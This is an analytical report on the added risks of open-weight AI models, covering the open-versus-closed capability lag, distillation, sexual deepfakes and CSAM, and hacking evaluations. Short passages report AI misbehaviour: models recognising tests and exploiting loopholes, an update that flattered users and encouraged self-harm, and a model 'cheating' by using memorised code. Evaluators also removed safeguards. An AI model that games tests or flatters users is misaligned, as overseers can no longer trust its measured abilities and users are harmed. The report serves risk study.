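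### What a test before release can't measure

Developers test a model with the methods available at the time, but people can keep using the weights for years. OpenAI gave gpt-oss only basic tools, such as a web browser and a command line. Wallace and colleagues note that more elaborate software, which lets a model keep track of its progress and delegate tasks to copies of itself, had improved results in earlier research. Their training data was also fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Better data or training methods could make the same weights more dangerous.

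Cheaper computing would let more people make such changes. If prices fell by 90%, a modification that costs $1 million today would cost $100,000. OpenAI's assumption of a well-funded adversary partly covers this possibility, but it doesn't cover techniques that nobody has invented yet.

Another problem is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, as Tse and colleagues report, and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model might therefore appear safer or less capable than it is in real use. Worst-case training probably reduces this problem, because it rewards the model for doing well at dangerous tasks, but only for the abilities researchers think to train.

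A test that finds no danger is therefore weaker evidence than one that does. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

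### Closed safeguards fail too

Closed models' safeguards also fail, as defenders of open models can fairly point out, but this doesn't make open and closed models equally risky. The relevant comparison, as in the test for a novel risk, is between how often safeguards fail to stop a malicious user of the published model and how often they would fail if it had stayed closed.

In the invented fraud example, where the closed model's safeguards stopped half of the fraudsters, publishing the weights added $800,000 of fraud a year. Publishing would have added $1.44 million if the safeguards had stopped nine in ten, and $160,000 if they had stopped one in ten.

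Real closed models vary just as widely. In the gpt-oss study, o3 refused only 0.7% of the time on the cybersecurity tests, so its refusals would have given almost no protection against someone seeking help with those tasks, though OpenAI could still have monitored and banned the user. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 open and closed models from ten developers on biology questions, including some that models should decline to answer. Results on the questions that models should decline differed by more than 90 percentage points between models, so an analyst can't assume a typical failure rate for closed models. An unmodified open model's refusals also don't show how often it would fail against a determined adversary, who can remove them.

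One recommendation to OpenAI was to score closed models with their refusals counted as failures, then see how much an open model could fill the gaps. This would have measured something close to the difference. OpenAI declined because most of its biology tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous questions, and closed models rarely refused the substitutes. That was a reasonable objection to using those tests, but measuring the difference would require another set of questions.

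A comparison on release day may also understate the difference, because the developer of a closed model can fix failures found later. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

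## How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models have usually reached a given level of ability some months after the best closed ones. This lag gives defenders time to prepare for a new capability before it appears in an open model, which no developer can withdraw.

### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, researchers score both kinds of model on a common scale, then find how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this in June 2026 with an index from Artificial Analysis. Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model as of June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Because the 3.4-month lag is based on past scores, it doesn't show how long an open model would take to reach 60.

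The nonprofit research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January 2023 and October 2025, open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. From January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and 8 points (90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points). Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These figures average the lag on each day of the period, and the time lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

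The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5, so by score alone Kimi was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty range for Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and a two-point difference could easily be noise. Epoch therefore re-estimates all the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the runs. This rule is generous to open models. If the open model's main estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag for 2026 would be six months instead of four. The rise in the lag from three months to four is smaller than this two-month difference, so it is weak evidence that open models are falling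 further behind.

Older estimates of the gap were longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, reports that Meta's Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. The gap was shorter for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the first really capable open equivalent, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later. As late as August 2025, Epoch AI cited an earlier estimate of 5 to 22 months for open models of any size. In October 2025 its figure was three months. That figure is an average going back to January 2023, so most of the drop must come from a change in method.

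The lag also varies between developers. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's new Ergo 177 days behind.

### Why one number isn't enough

A model can catch up on one task and remain far behind on another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. For computer hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found four to seven. The analyst firm RedMonk found that Kimi K3 came third on a well-known coding benchmark but tenth on an index of more practical work, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The relevant lag for a particular danger is therefore the one for that kind of task, if someone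 has measured it.

Benchmark scores may also make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI points to evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. A plausible reason is that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 had impressive scores in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

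The true lag may also be longer because closed developers sometimes keep their best models unreleased, so outsiders can't evaluate them.

Other errors can overstate the lag. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured service can lower a model's score. Benchmarks also usually test a model as its developer released it, but an adversary could fine-tune it for one dangerous subject, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The lag in that subject might then be shorter than the general figure suggests.

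### Is distillation keeping open models close?

Distillation, in the sense used in this dispute, means sending a strong model a large number of questions and training another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and the White House stepped up similar accusations against Chinese companies in July 2026.

These companies have good reason to look for shortcuts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Distillation might reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance several-fold, though the essay describes the evidence as patchy. Part of it comes from an experiment in which DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models:

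| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition problems) | AIME (harder competition problems) | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process each piece of text. The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost more than half of it on the other two tests. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate what distillation had achieved.

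Distillation doesn't take an enormous amount of data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. But a developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings probably also has to let it learn by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing power and can't be replaced by copying another model's answers. The essay concludes that distillation reduces the disadvantage of having a tenth of the computing power but probably doesn't eliminate it.

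There are other explanations for how open developers keep up. Some copy ideas. For example, several companies built reasoning models within months of seeing OpenAI do it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for that model's results is that Z.AI's staff are good at their jobs, and notes that the GLM series goes back to 2021. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that companies now make much of their progress after a model ships, through further training or by giving it more time to work on each problem.

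If open models stay close to closed ones mainly through distillation, closed developers could lengthen the lag by blocking customers who send suspicious numbers of queries, or by offering their strongest models only to customers they trust. Such measures would achieve little if the main reason is open developers' own research. The public evidence suggests that both contribute, but does not show how much.

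### What the lag means for novel risks

While open models trail closed ones, they are rarely the first to have a capability, but they make it available without a provider who can refuse users. This can still be a novel risk, because a closed developer might have stopped some of those users.

The lag is useful if defenders spend it preparing. Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous capability in month 0, open models match it in month 4, and defenders need six months from month 0 to prepare. Exposure then lasts two months, from month 4 to month 6. If defenders start in month 0, the calculation is:

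exposure = preparation time − lag (or zero, if the lag is longer)

Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Open models catch up | Defenders are ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months |
| The lag is three months | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| The lag is six months | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |
| Defenders get the closed model a month early | Month 4 | Month 5 | 1 month |
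| Defenders notice the capability two months late | Month 4 | Month 8 | 4 months |

Whether there is any exposure in this example therefore depends on which of Epoch's two rules for catching up is used, the one that gives four months or the one that gives six. AISI has warned that a shorter lag in hacking ability leaves defenders less time to prepare, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports.

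Delaying the open release by two months would also remove the exposure, if nobody else published an equally capable model in the meantime. Some developers already publish weights some time after announcing a model. @IT reports that RedMonk found this delay has generally been growing, though increasingly for commercial reasons.

The calculation assumes that the closed model's safeguards are perfect between months 0 and 4, but an attacker who gets past them doesn't have to wait for an open model. It also assumes that defenders can finish preparing. If there is no good defence against a harm, the lag only postpones the problem. Individual gaps also vary so much that a cautious defender would plan for a short lag rather than the average one. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

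### Who can run an open model

Even when an open model catches up with closed ones, most people can't run it at home. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that Epoch AI priced at under $2,500 in August 2025, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Holding the parameters alone would take 44 of these cards, at a cost of up to $110,000. The text the model is working on would need still more memory, so in practice Kimi K3 has to run on data-centre hardware.

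A single RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. The weights take up roughly two-thirds of the card's memory, and most of the rest holds data the model stores about the conversation as it runs. Longer conversations need more memory, so the largest model that fits is smaller for long tasks. Some developers publish both models that fit on the card and much larger ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 series, for example, includes a 2.4-trillion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter model that would fit.

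People without the hardware can rent it or pay a hosting company to run the model for them. According to @IT, Kimi K3 costs about half as much to use as Claude Opus 4.8. If one hosting company refuses a customer, they can try another, and someone who rents bare machines and installs the model themselves may face much less scrutiny.

Frontier performance reaches home computers later, in different and much smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was between 6.3 and 7.4 months on two benchmarks and a composite index, but 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits Epoch's caution that developers may optimize small models for particular benchmarks, which would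 make the lag in ordinary use somewhat longer.

A more recent forecast predicts a longer lag. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090, a gaming card, in late 2027, and called this conservative. GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from March 2026, so the card would run an equivalent of that closed model more than a year and a half later.

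In the example above, defenders were ready by month 6. If a version for home computers arrives between months 6 and 12, the risk during the two months of exposure comes mainly from people who can buy or rent data-centre hardware or find someone willing to host the model. A defence that takes a year to build could still be unfinished when anyone with a good gaming computer can run the model.

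## Sexual images of real people and children

People have used open image generators, many of which run on a phone, to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and sexual images of real adults without their consent, known as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). NCII is the misuse for which Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk in 2024.

### From Photoshop to fine-tuning

Fake sexual images are much older than Stable Diffusion. People made them in Photoshop, and later face-swapping software made the job easier. Kapoor and colleagues cite research from 2020 which found that a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. They treat these earlier methods as the baseline for comparison with open models.

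They think open models made the problem worse in two ways. A user can fine-tune an open image generator on photographs of a particular person and then produce any number of new images of that person. Once somebody shares the altered model, others can use it with much less skill than Photoshop requires. A skilled forger presumably gains little from this, so most of the added harm probably comes from people who could not have made a convincing fake before. The developer of a closed model can block requests for such images, whereas users of Stable Diffusion easily got around its filter.

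Kapoor and colleagues see few good defences. The culprits are often individuals targeting someone they know, and they can share the results in anonymous or encrypted channels. Social media companies can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images, but people can always use a model to make new ones. Better filters in future models would not affect the models people already have. But the analysis is preliminary. It relies on reported incidents and does not estimate how many images open models added.

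### Almost 35,000 models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied fine-tuned variants of open image generators on two hosting sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. On Civitai, they collected all 34,439 variants that creators had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant that the variant made photorealistic pictures of a named person. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022.

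Four-fifths of these variants used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. Many creators reported using as few as 20 pictures of the person, and according to one tutorial, a consumer computer could produce results in 15 minutes. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

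The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open generator from Black Forest Labs. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of these targeted women.

The evidence of sexual use is less direct. Only 257 of those 2,080 variants had names that pointed to sexual content, usually because the subject was an adult performer. On Civitai, 14.5% of the celebrity variants were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% were tagged "nude". The true share made for sexual images could be much higher, because Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people gives creators a reason to hide a variant's purpose. But a "sexy" tag doesn't prove that anyone used the variant to make a sexual image. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, and they could not observe what users did with the files. The study shows that people adapt open models on a large scale to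 depict real women, but not how many sexual images resulted.

Uploads of model variants that depict celebrities jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. Stable Diffusion, another open image generator, had already been available for two years when Flux was released. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to Flux's better images and cheaper customization. The timing doesn't rule out other causes, such as growth in the site's popularity, but it suggests that a new open model can add to a harm even when an older one is already available and can't be withdrawn.

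### Open models and child sexual abuse material

There is more direct evidence that offenders use open models to make sexual images of children. *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) found that people had used models and techniques from the open-source community to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The study was by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child safety nonprofit. Thorn had examined a sample of online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse, where realistic AI-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse files that members shared in June 2023. About 66% of the AI-generated images looked like photographs.

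Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) updates these numbers. The AI-generated share of files had stayed at around 1%, but 82.8% of these images now looked like photographs. In the dark-web communities, the most popular tools for making them were modified versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model released in October 2022. Some offenders had fine-tuned models on images of real abuse to create new images of the same children.

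This is a strong candidate for a novel risk because it depends on retraining a model on illegal material and running it where no company can see the results, both of which open weights make possible. Thorn worked on both reports, so the second does not independently confirm the first, but it mentions that other organizations' investigations found similar trends.

Even at 1% of the files, AI-generated images can do serious damage. Investigators examine abuse images partly to identify children who need rescuing, and Thorn warns that realistic fakes make this harder. The fine-tuned models also revictimize the children in real abuse images.

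Part of the problem with Stable Diffusion 1.5 came from its training data. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known abuse images in a public dataset that developers had used to train such models. LAION, the nonprofit that curated the dataset, withdrew it after learning of the finding. Thorn also blames the combination of adult sexual images and harmless pictures of children in the training data. Developers can avoid both problems in future models, although offenders could still try to fine-tune those models on the excluded material.

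### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025. That was 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). But the number of reports, each of which can cover many images, rose by 154%, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives a figure for still images in the first half of 2026.

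| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | – |
| Images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | – |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Still images only | About 7,000 | Over 4,500 | 6,310 |

The approximate figures for 2024 come from dividing the 2025 total by 1.14, since the total rose by 14% in 2025. They imply that still images fell by about a third that year while videos rose sharply. In the first half of 2026, analysts found still images at almost three times the 2025 rate.

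The 491 reports of AI-generated material made up only about 0.16% of the 311,610 reports of all kinds that the IWF confirmed in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The count probably misses some images because analysts often recognize an image as synthetic only when they already know the victim it depicts.

The IWF and Childline, a British helpline for children, also run Report Remove, a service that lets children report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may have come from ordinary editing software.

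These counts show that the problem is growing, but they don't separate images made with open models from images made with closed ones. The case against open weights in particular rests on work like Thorn's, which looked at the tools offenders use.

### Grok and the closed-model comparison

In early 2026, a closed service caused a similar scandal. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, briefly let users make sexualised images of real people, including one of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, according to a Politico story relayed in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) claims that Grok contributed to millions of sexually explicit images, some of them of minors, but doesn't explain how they were counted. The number would depend heavily on whether images of people in bikinis count as explicit.

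The Grok case shows that a company can cause this harm without publishing any weights. Grok's users needed no graphics card or fine-tuned model, and they could post the results on the same site. The IWF's figures for early 2026 may include images from Grok or other closed services, so attributing the rise to open models would require further evidence.

For someone who wants to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph, a closed service with safeguards as weak as Grok's were is about as useful as an open model. But X could still change Grok. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports that X announced new limits on the image tool after the backlash, and that several countries restricted access to X. Nobody can impose such limits on copies of Stable Diffusion. Grok is also a poor substitute for the retraining that offenders in Thorn's sample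 did, since a company that keeps its weights can refuse to train them on abuse images. Openness therefore seems to matter most for models retrained on images of a particular victim, and less for one-off images that a closed service with weak safeguards would also make.

### Why most remedies leave general models alone

Kapoor and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to stop the spread of general image models, because so many people have them and they run on ordinary devices. They support action against variants tailored for NCII. The Oxford figures are another reason to target variants instead. Only 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants in the hand-labelled sample depicted identifiable people, and 4% had openly sexual names, so withdrawing the base model would also affect many people who use it for other purposes. This argument is weaker for Flux, where 29% of variants depicted identifiable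 people.

Hosting sites can remove variants without restricting the base model. On Civitai, 2,804 accounts had uploaded celebrity variants, and one of those accounts had uploaded 975. Banning the busiest uploaders would therefore remove many variants, though almost half of the accounts had uploaded only one. People can also share variants privately, where neither the hosts nor the Oxford researchers would see them.

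Enforcement on the two sites was uneven. Civitai prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors and had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for CSAM. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants there for making photorealistic images of minors. But Civitai's rules did not clearly prohibit variants depicting adults without their consent if the sample pictures on the page were not sexual. Hugging Face had a stricter rule on consent and far fewer such variants, but still hosted almost 200.

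Acting against variants is less effective if a general tool can do the same thing without retraining. In July 2026 the watchdog AI Forensics reported that seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when given a plain prompt, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). The report also found that only 3% of tools had any moderation, evidently in a larger sample. A host that removed only tools advertised for sexual use could miss many general tools that can produce these images.

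Some campaigners have targeted a single general-purpose model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. In 2024, David Evan Harris and David Willner planned an essay, with advice from Thorn, about hosting sites' role in distributing it. Targeting this model is easier to justify than banning image generators as a class, because it was trained on abuse images. But Hawkins and colleagues later found that the base model still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face.

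The IWF goes further and supports binding legislation that would require companies to build safer models. Such a law could prevent some new models from making the problem worse, as Flux may have done. It would not affect Stable Diffusion, which is already public. For new open models, it would have to require safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and nobody has reliably built these.

### Laws in the EU, the UK and the US

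Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate CSAM or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers selling or otherwise supplying such a system in the EU as well as using one, according to the text in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

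The ban also covers apps that don't advertise undressing. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* describes a requirement that providers have adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before putting a system on the market. A closed service can meet this by filtering requests. It is less clear what the developer of a general open model would have to do, since users can remove its filters. An official at Luxembourg's data protection authority has said the rules concern a system's purpose and use, not the technology itself, which suggests a narrow reading. The European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

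Early enforcement has focused on apps and the companies that help people find them. On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudify" apps, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators meant to enforce the Act.

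In February 2025 the UK government introduced an offence aimed more directly at models that produce CSAM, which covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator". By mid-2026, The Free Press Journal described the rules against adapting and distributing such models as law, with up to five years in prison for developing one. Because the offence includes possession, police can act against someone who already has the weights, even though the developer can't recall them. For images of adults, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an intimate deepfake without consent. Sharing one was already an offence.

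American federal law mainly regulates the images rather than the models that generate them. Prosecutors have charged people over AI-generated images of minors, including a man whose arrest the Justice Department announced in May 2024. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Act does not restrict the publication of image models, and it does not apply to a fake that its creator never shares or threatens to share.

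## Cyberattacks

Attackers had software for finding security flaws long before language models could help them. Fuzzing tools bombard a program with odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit is a free toolkit for testing a network's defences that intruders can also use. This is partly why Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in automated searches for flaws. They also knew of no case in which a malicious user had automated such a search with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools of this kind, but it was unclear whether any of them ran on open models. Defenders could also use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own code.

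Kapoor and colleagues stated that this judgement assumed defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best bug-finding tools and would invest in using them. It also assumed that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The judgement did not cover malware, which they left for a separate analysis, or models that carry out a whole attack by themselves, which some models can now do in simulations.

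### Seventy tasks and a simulated network

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute released its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. It graded the tasks into four levels of difficulty by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited someone technical with little security knowledge, and eight called for more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The US government's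 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 and also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

The second test was a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

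AISI estimated from these results a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's lag on the cyber range was longer than the new estimate, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives the range less weight than the 70 tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks hacking skill or can't follow a long plan.

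The open models were much cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro's attack was weaker. A fairer comparison uses only the short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, more than 44 times as much as V4-Pro at 28 cents. AISI calculated the costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other companies, so an actual bill could differ.

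AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Refusals hardly affected the results, because V4-Pro declined only a few tasks and AISI got past this by asking again. But the range had no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so every model looks more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. This matters less for the lag between open and closed models, because both had the same advantage.

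### Kimi K3 and the leading American models

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before Moonshot published the weights, and reported the results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They used the same range and added ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known security flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) for each. An early milestone is crashing the program, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact scores.

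| Model | ExploitBench score | Full exploits, out of 41 | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US closed models | 76.2% | 20 (average) | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Ten attempts is a small sample, so Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are easy in a simulation, but on a monitored network each failure gives defenders another chance to detect the attacker. AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access.

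The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The versions sold to the public have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The table therefore compares what the models are capable of, not what a criminal could get from them. With its safeguards on, an American model would presumably score less than 76.2%, and possibly less than Kimi's 32.2%. The assessment doesn't include that score, although it would be more useful for estimating marginal risk.

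Kimi K3 was much closer to the American models on general tests than on hacking tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this. The White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, and Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so the copied answers would have included little advanced help of this kind. If that is right, closed developers' filters also slow the spread of hacking skill to open models. But the explanation depends on a disputed accusation, and Moonshot may have cared more about other skills.

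### GLM-5.3 closes part of the gap

Developers of open-weight models can also improve a model's hacking ability directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that on 14 August the company said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights. Z.AI then published them under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. When compressed, it would need five of the gaming cards described earlier, compared with 44 for Kimi K3.

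Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% versus 83.8% on the CyberGym test) but much worse at exploiting them (54.4% versus 78.0% on ExploitBench). Baptista and Chen noted that no one had independently verified these results.

Anthropic then ran its own tests on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). GLM-5.3's 12% success rate is consistent with Z.AI's 54.4% figure, because the benchmark's overall score includes credit for partial progress. Kimi K3, for example, scored 32.2% without completing an exploit.

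Mythos Preview dates from April, so GLM-5.3 was about four months behind on this measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, also estimated a lag of about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. AISI had warned in its July study that the lag it measured did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's large jump, but GLM-5.3 has now roughly matched that jump on this benchmark.

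In another Anthropic experiment, researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known flaw, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours, cost $20.40 and required 20 minutes of human attention. The people involved do this work for a living, so a novice might not have managed it in 20 minutes, or at all. For skilled people, though, the result suggests that the time between a flaw's announcement and an attack on it could shrink to hours.

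Anthropic sells controlled access to competing models, which gives it a reason to emphasize the dangers of open ones. But the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 stronger than earlier open models. In 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once. Kimi K3 had been the first open model to complete any, in August, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. In separate evaluations, which were not identical, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all twelve.

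Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill may come from memory. Irregular also asked it to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change by comparison, but this doesn't work for a flaw that was always there. In some runs, however, memory only supported something the model had already found, and Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models.

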